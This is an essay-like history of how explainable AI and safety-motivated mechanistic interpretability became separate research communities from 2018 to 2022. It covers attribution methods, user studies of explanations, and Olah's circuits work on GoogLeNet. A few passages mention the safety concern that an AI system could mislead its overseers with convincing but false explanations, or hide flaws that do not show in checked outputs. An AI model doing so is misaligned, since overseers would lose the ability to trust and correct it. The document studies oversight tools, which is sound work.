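# How explainable AI and safety-motivated interpretability became separate communities, 2018 to 2022

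## What the two communities had in common in 2018

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Between 2018 and 2022, the people doing this research separated into two communities. Explainable AI, or XAI, tries to make an AI system's outputs understandable to the people who use the system, oversee it or are affected by its decisions. Safety-motivated interpretability studies the insides of neural networks, mainly to reduce risks from advanced AI. Much of the safety-motivated work is now called mechanistic interpretability, which attempts to reverse-engineer the algorithms that a trained network has learned, and the community that grew around it uses the same name.

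In early 2018, an outsider would have had trouble telling the two communities apart. Their members studied the same networks with largely the same tools, and several of the best-known members had the same employer.

### Why a trained network is hard to understand

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that set the state of the art in that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognising what photographs show. Later papers often call the network InceptionV1. It takes in the red, green and blue values of every pixel in a photograph and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 classes. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the class "Labrador retriever" should get the highest probability.

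The layers of neurons are between the pixels and the probabilities. Each neuron multiplies numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds up the products and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. This output is the neuron's activation. One can picture a layer's activations as a cube. Two of its dimensions give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, which is a single detector applied at every position.

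A training algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled photographs until the outputs fit the labels. No engineer sets the weights by hand or enters a rule about ears or fur. GoogLeNet has about 7 million weights, according to the survey *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), which is few for its time compared with 60 million in the earlier AlexNet and 138 million in VGG-19.

Anyone with a copy of the network can read every one of these numbers, but they come with no explanation of what they mean. In Google's announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote that asking which neurons fire on a photograph normally gets an answer like "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which even an expert can do little with. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) had already complained in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that without understanding how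 such networks work, building better ones came down to trial and error.

Giving each neuron a meaning only partly helps. A single photograph produces tens of thousands of activations in GoogLeNet, too many for a person to go through. Some neurons are also polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes one in a late layer that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) points out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

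For this reason, researchers often prefer to talk about features. A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear, that a network represents either in one neuron or in a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A circuit is a group of features, and the weights between them, that carries out a computation. For example, GoogLeNet has a small circuit for detecting cars, in which a neuron responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom.

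### The tools in use by early 2018

A saliency map is a heatmap over a photograph that shows which pixels mattered most to a trained network's score for one class, such as "Labrador retriever". In the simplest version, the map is the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S(x) is the network's score for the class on image x. This is the rate at which the score would change with a tiny change in each pixel value. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed maps of this kind in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Later refinements include SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for many noisy copies of the photograph, and integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The map for a Labrador might highlight the head, but the viewer would have to guess which features of the head affected the score.

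LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, builds a local surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the network near one input. It needs no access to the network's internals. The method divides the photograph into patches, makes many copies with some of the patches hidden, and records the network's "Labrador retriever" probability for each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. This produces a score for each patch, and the scores show which parts of the picture a simple rule would need to reproduce the network's answer. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a well-known finding by Ribeiro and colleagues that a classifier separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

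SHAP, a 2017 method by Lundberg and Lee, also takes a network and one input and scores each part of the input, but it uses a rule from game theory for dividing the credit for a prediction fairly among parts that work together. Suppose GoogLeNet gives "Labrador retriever" 10% with the ear and the snout both hidden, 50% with only the ear visible, 40% with only the snout visible, and 90% with both visible. The ear adds 40 points if it is revealed first and 50 if it is revealed after the snout, so its Shapley value is the average, 45. The snout adds 30 or 40, so its value is 35. The two values sum to 80, the difference between 10% and 90%. An image divided into 20 patches has more than a million combinations of hidden and visible patches, so SHAP approximates the values.

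Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP are all attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output.

Probes test whether a given piece of information is present inside the network. To probe GoogLeNet for whether a dog is indoors, a researcher runs a few thousand labelled photographs through it, records the activations at one layer, trains a small classifier to predict "indoors" from those activations alone, and measures its accuracy. In 2017, Kim, Gilmer and colleagues at Google used a similar classifier to find the direction in a network's activations that separates examples of a human concept, such as stripes, from other examples. This direction is called a concept activation vector, and researchers can measure how much a shift along it changes the score for a class.

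A probe's high accuracy does not show whether the network uses the information. Activation patching, which came slightly later, tests this by replacing an internal activation with its value from another input and measuring the causal effect on the output. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the method's first application to neural networks to two papers from 2020.

Feature visualization shows what a chosen neuron, channel or class in a network responds to by generating a synthetic image that activates it strongly. The procedure starts from random noise rather than a photograph, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the activation, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 such steps for most of their images. Without further constraints, the result is a noisy pattern that activates the neuron but resembles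 nothing in the world, so they also shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly at every step.

Even a clear visualization can be misleading. One image in *Feature Visualization* suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated a varied set of images for the same neuron, some had no eyes, and the common element was the texture of fur. The neuron also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to the fur.

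Saliency maps and feature visualization both use the gradient with respect to an image's pixels. A saliency map displays that gradient for a given photograph, while feature visualization starts from noise and follows a gradient for thousands of steps. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* presented early forms of both.

Attribution methods yield post-hoc explanations, which explain a trained model that nobody designed to be understandable. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. Post-hoc explanations raise the problem of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes. A heatmap centred on a dog looks convincing whether or not the network relied on the dog. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, October 2018) proposed randomization tests, which check whether an explanation changes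 when the model's weights or training labels are randomized.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combined several of these tools on GoogLeNet. They labelled each neuron with its feature visualization, then estimated its effect on the output by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This gave attribution scores to features a person could recognise, instead of to pixels. For example, a floppy-ear detector fired and raised the probability of "Labrador retriever". People could use the same interface to explain a single classification or to study what the network had learned. Sparse autoencoders, which became popular from 2023, continue the search for better units than neurons. They are small networks trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned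 dictionary.

### Two aims, many of the same people

XAI had the wider audience. Wang and colleagues describe its techniques as ways to understand a model's behaviour, correct its errors and biases, and ultimately get users to accept and trust its predictions. Adebayo and colleagues also mention regulatory requirements. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a programme under the XAI name. The typical researcher came from machine learning or from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The typical product was a method that takes a trained model and a prediction and returns an explanation. Olah and colleagues observed in 2020 that people with a deep-learning background tended to want a benchmark for judging such work, while people from human-computer interaction tended to want user studies.

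Safety-motivated interpretability had much less of an identity in 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the typical mechanistic interpretability researcher of a few years later as coming from outside language processing, or even outside machine learning. These researchers were often drawn by the argument that language models posed an existential risk that deeper understanding could reduce. They typically published long, illustrated accounts of what particular neurons in one network do. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and compared the work to early cell biology.

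At Google Brain, then Google's deep-learning laboratory, people moved between the two kinds of question. Been Kim, Justin Gilmer and Ian Goodfellow co-wrote *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Goodfellow had also handled the review of *Feature Visualization* for the online journal *Distill*, and Gilmer was acting editor for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. That article's reviewers included Qiqi Yan, a co-inventor of integrated gradients, and Guillaume Alain, who had written a paper on linear probes with Yoshua Bengio. Its acknowledgements thank Martin Wattenberg, of Google's PAIR group for research on people and AI. They also thank Tom Brown, Catherine Olsson, Daniel Dewey, Ajeya Cotra, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety. Brown, Olsson and Amodei later co-wrote interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic. The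 article ends with the hope of "building fair, safe, and aligned AI systems" and does not divide these aims between different groups of people.

The reviews and acknowledgements show that some people in the two communities knew each other and shared some interests, but not that they shared a research programme. They also come from one laboratory, and XAI was a far larger field. By 2024, a Google Scholar search for "explainable AI" returned more than 200,000 results, according to Wang and colleagues. Still, in 2018 the future leaders of the safety-motivated work were reading and reviewing attribution research and thanking people who worked on it.

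A third community, NLP interpretability, makes the history more complicated than a two-way split. It consists of academics in natural language processing who have analysed language models since about 2016. They had their own workshops and relied on probes, attention maps and studies of single neurons well before the mechanistic community began studying language models.

### Dates, 2018 to 2022

- **2018:** Chris Olah, at Google Brain, makes his first attempts to explain neurons through their weights, according to the contributors' note in *Zoom In*.
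- **6 March 2018:** *Distill* publishes *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.
- **October 2018:** Adebayo and colleagues release their randomization tests.
- **2018:** NLP researchers hold the first BlackboxNLP workshop, by Saphra and Wiegreffe's account.
- **2019:** Olah presents the ideas behind circuits in a keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualization for explainable AI.
- **10 March 2020:** Olah and colleagues, now at the AI company OpenAI, publish *Zoom In*, which opens a series of articles called the Circuits thread.
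- **2020:** ACL, a leading NLP conference, opens a main track for interpretability, as Saphra and Wiegreffe report.
- **4 February 2021:** *Visualizing Weights* (2021), another article in the thread, compares understanding a network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program.
- **2021:** Members of the Circuits team, by then at Anthropic, turn to language models. Their report, by Elhage and colleagues, contains what Saphra and Wiegreffe call the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability.
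- **2022:** Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic describe induction heads, components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it.
- **2022:** Neel Nanda publishes a guide to the field which, in Saphra and Wiegreffe's reading, sets it apart by culture and research taste, without a strict technical definition.

There are three competing views of why the communities separated. In the explainable AI view, an explanation is for the person who receives it, so the work has to start from what that person needs to know or decide. In the safety view, a dangerous flaw may never show in the outputs people check, so researchers have to reverse-engineer the network itself. In the third view, there was always one field with overlapping questions and methods, and people split it through social habits of where they trained, where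 they posted their results and whose papers they read.

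## The explainable AI view: an explanation is for the person who receives it

By 2017, explainable AI had many methods for scoring pixels and words, but few of its researchers had studied what people want when they ask for an explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He wrote that most explainable AI researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He thought this was a mistake, because the experts who understand a model best are in a poor position to judge what will help a layperson.

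### How people explain things to one another

Miller's most important finding is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". One of his examples is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "Because she was hot" works if the questioner expected her to leave the door closed, but not if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is also a reason to do that.

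He applies this to an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. When a user asks why the program called one picture a spider instead of a beetle, it answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. It can leave out the eyes, wings and stinger, which a full account of the classification would have to include. The user then asks how the program knows there are eight legs, and the program highlights the legs it counted.

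The dialogue also illustrates two of Miller's other findings. Explanations are selective, because people pick one or two causes out of a very long list, with predictable biases. Explanations are also social, because the explainer adjusts the answer to what they think the listener believes, and the listener can question it. Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities, even when the probabilities are correct.

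This is hard to build into software because people often ask "Why X?" without stating the foil, so the system has to guess it. If the system avoids guessing by answering "why a spider and not anything else?", it has to give all the causes, which makes the answer longer than people want.

Miller distinguishes causal attribution, which is working out the causes of a decision, from explanation, which is conveying the relevant causes to someone. This distinction matters for the whole dispute between the two communities. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to turn down a loan application and gives the applicant a complete and correct map of how every weight contributed. An expert might be able to construct an explanation from the map, but the applicant cannot, so on Miller's account the bank has explained nothing to them.

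### Why a simplified model may not be an explanation

Many XAI methods of the time, like LIME, produced a local approximation of the model, and most produced nothing like Miller's dialogue. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) argue that such approximations work like scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows these limits can use Newtonian physics safely, but a loan applicant who receives a list of weights does not know where the approximation stops holding and may take it for a description of how the bank's model works in general.

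A linear approximation gives each feature a single weight, and Mittelstadt and colleagues use another of Miller's insect examples to show what this leaves out. Someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If they learn it has only three wings, they will still think it is a bee, presumably one that lost a wing. If they learn it has two, they may decide it is a fly, so the effect of losing a wing depends on how many are lost. They would call the creature a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings, so the effect of the legs depends on the wings. One weight for wings and one for legs cannot represent either dependence.

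The person running the method also has to choose what replaces the parts it removes. Replacing parts of a photograph with grey makes pixels that were already grey seem to have no effect on the answer. Blurring those parts instead makes the network seem to use only fine texture and ignore colour.

Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to give the affected person a contrastive explanation, in the form of altered data that would have led to a different decision. One method of this kind, which Wachter helped to develop, finds the altered data *c* by solving:

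arg min<sub>c</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

Here *x* is the person's real data, f(c) is the model's score for the altered data c, T is the score the person needed, and d(c, x) is the distance between the altered and real data. The maximisation over λ puts a very large penalty on any gap between f(c) and T, which rules out data that miss the target. The minimisation then selects the remaining candidate closest to the real data.

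Suppose an applicant who earns £30,000 gets a score of 0.4, and the bank lends at 0.5 or above. The search might return the same applicant with an income of £34,000, so the bank can say that £34,000 would have been enough. This is true of the model itself, not just of an approximation to it. The applicant can also act on it, for example by correcting a wrong income figure or applying again after a raise.

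Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the method returns only a single alternative, which may have nothing to do with what the person wants to know. For example, an applicant who suspects discrimination learns little if the alternative is about income.

### How to tell whether an explanation works

If an explanation is for its recipient, researchers have to test it on recipients. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that the field mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed three levels of evaluation.

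Application-grounded evaluation is the most demanding kind and uses real people and real tasks. To test an explanation meant for doctors, researchers would have doctors use it while diagnosing patients and check whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to include explanations written by humans as a baseline. Human-grounded evaluation is cheaper and uses laypeople on simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers pick a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses, and try to improve it.

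The three levels depend on each other. Using few features is a reasonable stand-in for interpretability only if earlier experiments showed that people understand models with few features better. Without those experiments, a researcher can keep reducing the number of features without helping anyone understand the model.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that an explanation is unnecessary when mistakes do little harm or when long use has shown that the system works, as with a machine that sorts post by postcode. People need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. A lender may want a fair model without being able to list every kind of unfairness in advance, and an explanation might reveal one that the lender had not considered.

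### What happened when researchers tested explanations on people

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments at Microsoft with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, and all but one group had the help of a linear regression model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Half of the people with each model could see its coefficients, and the other half saw a black box. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference between the groups that had a model came from how the screen presented it.

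For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow the model more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Surprisingly, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box (p = 0.003). The second experiment found the same result with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth.

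Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, and their last two experiments fit this explanation. When people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, those who later saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When people saw an on-screen note that an apartment was unusual, the gap between the clear model and the black box almost disappeared.

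This result matters to the dispute between the two communities because the explanation was perfectly faithful and still made people worse at catching an error. The coefficients on the screen were the entire model. The result calls for caution because the participants were laypeople recruited online, and in the first two experiments they received a flat $2.50 regardless of how well they did. A professional with money at stake might have looked more closely at the three bathrooms.

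But experts have problems with these tools too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists used SHAP and generalized additive models. People can read a generalized additive model directly because each feature contributes separately to the prediction. The team interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched eleven others use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197 more. Jude (2020), who summarised the study for a Virginia Tech course, reports that the data scientists tended to over-trust the tools.

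A smaller study, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), had more encouraging results. Ten machine-learning practitioners tried a new explanation tool on a practical task. Most answered the questions successfully, although they struggled with background concepts such as how likely each class is before one looks at the input. Their difficulties suggest that even specialists need a tutorial. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the tool helped.

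Earlier experiments had seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) re-examined these results in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and noticed that the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. Four of their examples are below.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
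| Predicting income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

When an AI is more accurate than people, an explanation can raise their accuracy simply by persuading them to agree with it. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They had 1,626 participants decide whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants earned more for correct answers. For the reviews, they also got a bonus if they passed 90% accuracy, which they could not do by copying the AI because it was right 84% of the time.

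On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, which was better than either people or the AI alone. When the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, they scored 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. On the other two tasks, the AI's help also raised scores, and explanations added no significant further gain.

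The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation instead raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people, who learned to rely on it less.

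Bansal and colleagues also tested better explanations, prepared by humans, but accuracy did not improve significantly. On the LSAT, 63% of participants found the AI's assistance helpful when it came with human-written arguments, including one for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate.

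All of these studies were experiments. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) instead drew on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations to find out how companies were using explanations. Most of the explanations went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug models. Of eight deployments the paper lists, five served engineers, and the others served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None served the borrower or the person whose post a moderator might remove. One deployment dealt with access to Medicare and used counterfactual explanations, the kind that Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend for affected people, but the people who read them were engineers.

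The interviewees gave practical reasons for this. Explanations often conflicted with what subject experts believed, partly because the models had learned accidental correlations. Some explanations took too long to compute or risked leaking private data. Many organisations also had no clear idea of why they wanted explanations, and one research scientist described strong pressure from "higher-ups". The sample leaned towards members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so it may well overstate how much attention the average company gave to explainability.

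Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) brought engineers, academics, lawyers and policymakers together for a day to work out a shared vocabulary, and described the meeting in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later research has not settled whether explanations improve decisions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, describes the earlier results as mixed. Explanations that give causes have helped people notice when an AI is wrong, while overly complex ones have misled them. People working with an AI still often do worse than the AI alone.

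*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for the mixture. It measures how much an explanation could improve a decision when the person already has their own knowledge and the AI's prediction. In a reanalysis of two earlier studies, all three types of explanation reliably helped people spot deceptive reviews. In sentiment classification, where people judge whether a review is positive, explanations contained little that people had not already taken into account. This difference is plausible because people on their own do barely better than chance at spotting deceptive reviews, while most adults can tell whether a beer review is positive.

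The evidence is also narrow given the number of papers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis of how well people and AI work together, includes ten studies that told participants how they were doing, only four of which tested explanations. The study by Bansal and colleagues, which used beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions, supplies more of the results in this group than any other.

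Language models have made it easy to produce explanations that sound good, but such explanations did not help participants in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Of the 80 participants who saw only the AI's prediction, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among those who also saw a neutral explanation, and lower among those who saw one designed to persuade. The comparison was exploratory and needs repeating, but its result is consistent with the 2020 finding on wrong answers.

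Many explanations that looked sensible to their designers did not help users or made them worse at the task. These results reflect poorly on XAI's products, but they support its argument about method, because researchers found the failures only by testing the explanations on people.

### False explanations and systems that nobody is watching

Researchers who worry about advanced AI can object that a person may be satisfied with a false explanation. Miller comes close to conceding this when he writes that, if the aim is to win a user's trust, a convincing explanation might sometimes be preferable to the true one. Someone who fears that an AI system could mislead its overseers would see a convincing but false explanation as the danger.

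Mittelstadt and colleagues take the problem more seriously, warning that a company could use explanations to discourage people from contesting a decision, for example by citing a postcode that stands in for a legally protected characteristic. To make decisions easier to dispute, they propose that companies keep records outsiders can audit, tell people where an approximation stops being reliable, and let them argue back. The experiments suggest another safeguard, judging explanations by people's decisions rather than by how much people liked the explanations. The LSAT arguments failed by that standard, although users found them helpful.

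Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further than either. She argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm, so high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand from the start. A model that people can read directly doesn't need a second model to explain it, which could be unfaithful to the first. Her examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models did as well as complex ones, which counters the usual worry that simple models are less accurate.

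I think Rudin's argument is strong where an organisation can choose its model, as a court or a bank usually can. But the apartment experiments used the sort of model she recommends, and people who could read it still missed its mistakes. Her advice also does little for anyone who has to deal with a large network that somebody else has already trained, and safety researchers worry most about those networks.

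The other objection from the safety side is that some failures have no user to explain anything to. A system may run unattended, or its outputs may look fine to everyone who checks them until they matter. XAI has a partial answer, since Doshi-Velez and Kim list safety among the reasons for wanting explanations, because nobody can write down every situation in which a complex system might fail. The engineer or auditor who has to act on what researchers discover inside a network is also a recipient. *Explanations are a Means to an End* applies its measure to mechanistic interpretability on this basis, assessing how much the findings help someone identify threats to a model's behaviour.

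In Miller's account, people usually ask for an explanation when something surprises them, and the outcome they expected becomes the foil, the alternative against which the explanation compares what happened. A flaw that has not yet affected any output surprises nobody, so a method that depends on someone asking "why this instead of that?" has no question to answer.

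## The safety view: reverse-engineer the network itself

Shortly before Chris Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". The colleague had judged the whole field by saliency maps. Olah wanted sceptics like this to reconsider his work, so he called it mechanistic interpretability to distinguish it from saliency maps.

Olah recalled this story in 2024, years after the walk and when the name was already popular, in two social media posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote in their history of the term. He had mentioned the colleague's remark in an earlier recorded talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023), but he did not connect it there with saliency maps or with the name, so the 2024 posts are the only evidence for that link.

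The motive is still plausible. Saliency maps were then the dominant interpretability method in computer vision. By the time the Circuits thread began in 2020, several papers had questioned them, including one by Adebayo and colleagues that proposed randomization tests.

At OpenAI, Olah also wanted to work out how a network's weights map to algorithms. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he pointed out that nobody can directly write a program that classifies images, but people can train a network that does. He wanted to know how the network does it, which a saliency map does not explain.

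### Why read the weights

Olah set out his reasoning in an informal essay of June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. It starts from the fact that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input. This makes it impossible to find out what a network does in every case by testing each one. Even a 10-by-10 image of black or white pixels has 2<sup>100</sup> possible versions, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years, and a colour photograph has far more possible versions.

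Olah writes that he was once quite invested in the idea that most of these images are meaningless noise and that only realistic ones matter. He gave it up because realistic images also vary in a huge number of ways. For example, any object could enter a photograph from any side.

Researchers can avoid the problem by studying toy networks with very few inputs. They can also examine a network's behavior only near one input, which is roughly how Olah describes saliency maps. The gradient for one photograph of a Labrador gives no information about a photograph of the same dog taken from the other side.

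People who reverse-engineer software have a better way around the problem. They work out what a compiled program does without its source code, even though the program may accept as many inputs as a neural network. They can do this because the compiled code is a finite description of what the program does with every input. A single instruction to add 5 to a number, for example, works for every number. A network's weights and architecture are also a finite description, since together they determine the output for every input. The largest language models of 2022 had hundreds of billions of weights, but Olah replies that a compiled operating system is also very large, and people have often managed to understand such programs in the end.

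He matches the parts of a program with the parts of a network as follows.

| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary code | Weights |
| Processor that runs the code | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations of a layer |
| Variable | Neuron or direction that represents a feature |

If the comparison is right, understanding a network should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated program. Olah therefore warns against expecting short explanations or a standard procedure, and is prepared to accept a result as long as the source code of Linux. A bank customer would not consider that an explanation. It is also very different from what Miller recommends, which is to pick out one or two causes that suit the listener.

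### Where the analogy needs an assumption

The claim that a network's weights are a finite description of it requires no assumption. Researchers can also copy, run and edit a network as freely as any program. In his 2023 talk, Olah described this as an enormous advantage over neuroscience, where nobody can record every neuron, look up the strength of every connection or send a colleague an identical brain.

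It is less certain whether people can understand the description. A weight connects two activations, and it means nothing to someone who does not know what both represent, just as the instruction y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. A layer's activations can have thousands of dimensions, so the problem of too many possibilities returns inside the network. Software engineers avoid this problem because computer memory divides into variables that people can understand one at a time. Olah says that mechanistic interpretability likewise needs activations to divide into parts that people can understand separately.

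He gives a reason to expect this. Computer memory is easy to divide up partly because programmers prefer it that way, and partly because processors work on whole bytes, which encourages people to store one thing per byte. Something like the second reason applies to networks, because the function that turns negative sums into zero acts on each neuron separately, which makes it useful to represent one feature per neuron. The first reason does not apply, because no programmer arranges a network's activations to be readable. Polysemantic neurons show that networks often do not represent one feature per neuron.

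Another difference is that an engineer reverse-engineering a compiled program knows a readable version once existed, because the program was compiled from source code. Olah noted in his talk that training goes straight from an objective to a set of weights, with nothing like source code in between. A researcher reverse-engineering a network therefore has to assume that there is something readable to recover.

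Olah also concedes that "feature" is surprisingly hard to define. If a feature is a property that people can put into words, the definition leaves out anything a network represents that people do not understand. If it is any function of the input, then "car or cat" is as much a feature as "car". He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's activations can be divided. But this definition assumes that such units exist, so it is not evidence that they do.

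### How a network detects a car

Evidence has to come from actual networks, and Olah and colleagues offered some in *Zoom In*, mostly from GoogLeNet. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
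3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks that perform different tasks.

They borrowed the format from the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept versions of the first two, but the third was badly wrong.

The best evidence for the first claim comes from curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation. When the researchers slowly rotated an image of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation began firing. They also worked out from the weights how the network builds these detectors out of simpler ones in earlier layers. Then they set all the weights of a new circuit by hand, and their detectors behaved much like the originals. This is a demanding test, because a mistaken reading of the weights would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently.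 However, it cannot rule out that the original neurons also respond to something rare that nobody has tried.

A car detector in one of GoogLeNet's later layers shows how a circuit combines features. Neurons in the layer below respond to car windows, car bodies and wheels. A grid of weights connects each of these neurons to the car neuron, with one weight for each position in the patch of image that the car neuron covers. The lower neuron excites the car neuron where the weight is positive and inhibits it where the weight is negative. Because of these weights, the car neuron responds to windows above wheels.

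Suppose, with invented numbers, that a window adds 2 to a neuron's input at the top and subtracts 1 at the bottom, that wheels do the reverse, and that a car body adds 1 anywhere. An ordinary car gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, so the neuron fires. An upside-down car gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, so the neuron outputs zero. Anyone who had read these weights could predict, without testing an image of an upside-down car, that the neuron would not fire for one. A saliency map of an ordinary car would not reveal this.

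In many of the circuits in *Zoom In*, two features connect through an intermediate step rather than directly. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together to get a single grid, which ignores one of the operations that set negative values to zero.

The next layer of GoogLeNet spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of giving it a neuron of its own. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and they attribute it to the network having more features to represent than neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so a later layer can usually distinguish which of the two made a neuron fire. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles, so features can share neurons with only a little interference.

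When a dog neuron also responds to cars, anyone reading its outgoing weights can't tell whether a given weight concerns dogs or cars. The first claim in *Zoom In* allows for this by defining features as directions rather than single neurons, but researchers then have to find the right directions. By 2023, Olah thought the whole approach would be useful for safety only if superposition could be solved. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to solve it.

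The evidence for the third claim was thin, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four vision networks, along with detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture. If the claim is false, researchers can still study circuits, but they have to start afresh with each network that matters.

### What safety researchers hoped to do with it

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, published before *Zoom In*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) described why Olah thought such work could make advanced AI less dangerous. Hubinger stressed that the post was his own interpretation, but Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments. The post lists four uses for such work, in Olah's order of importance.

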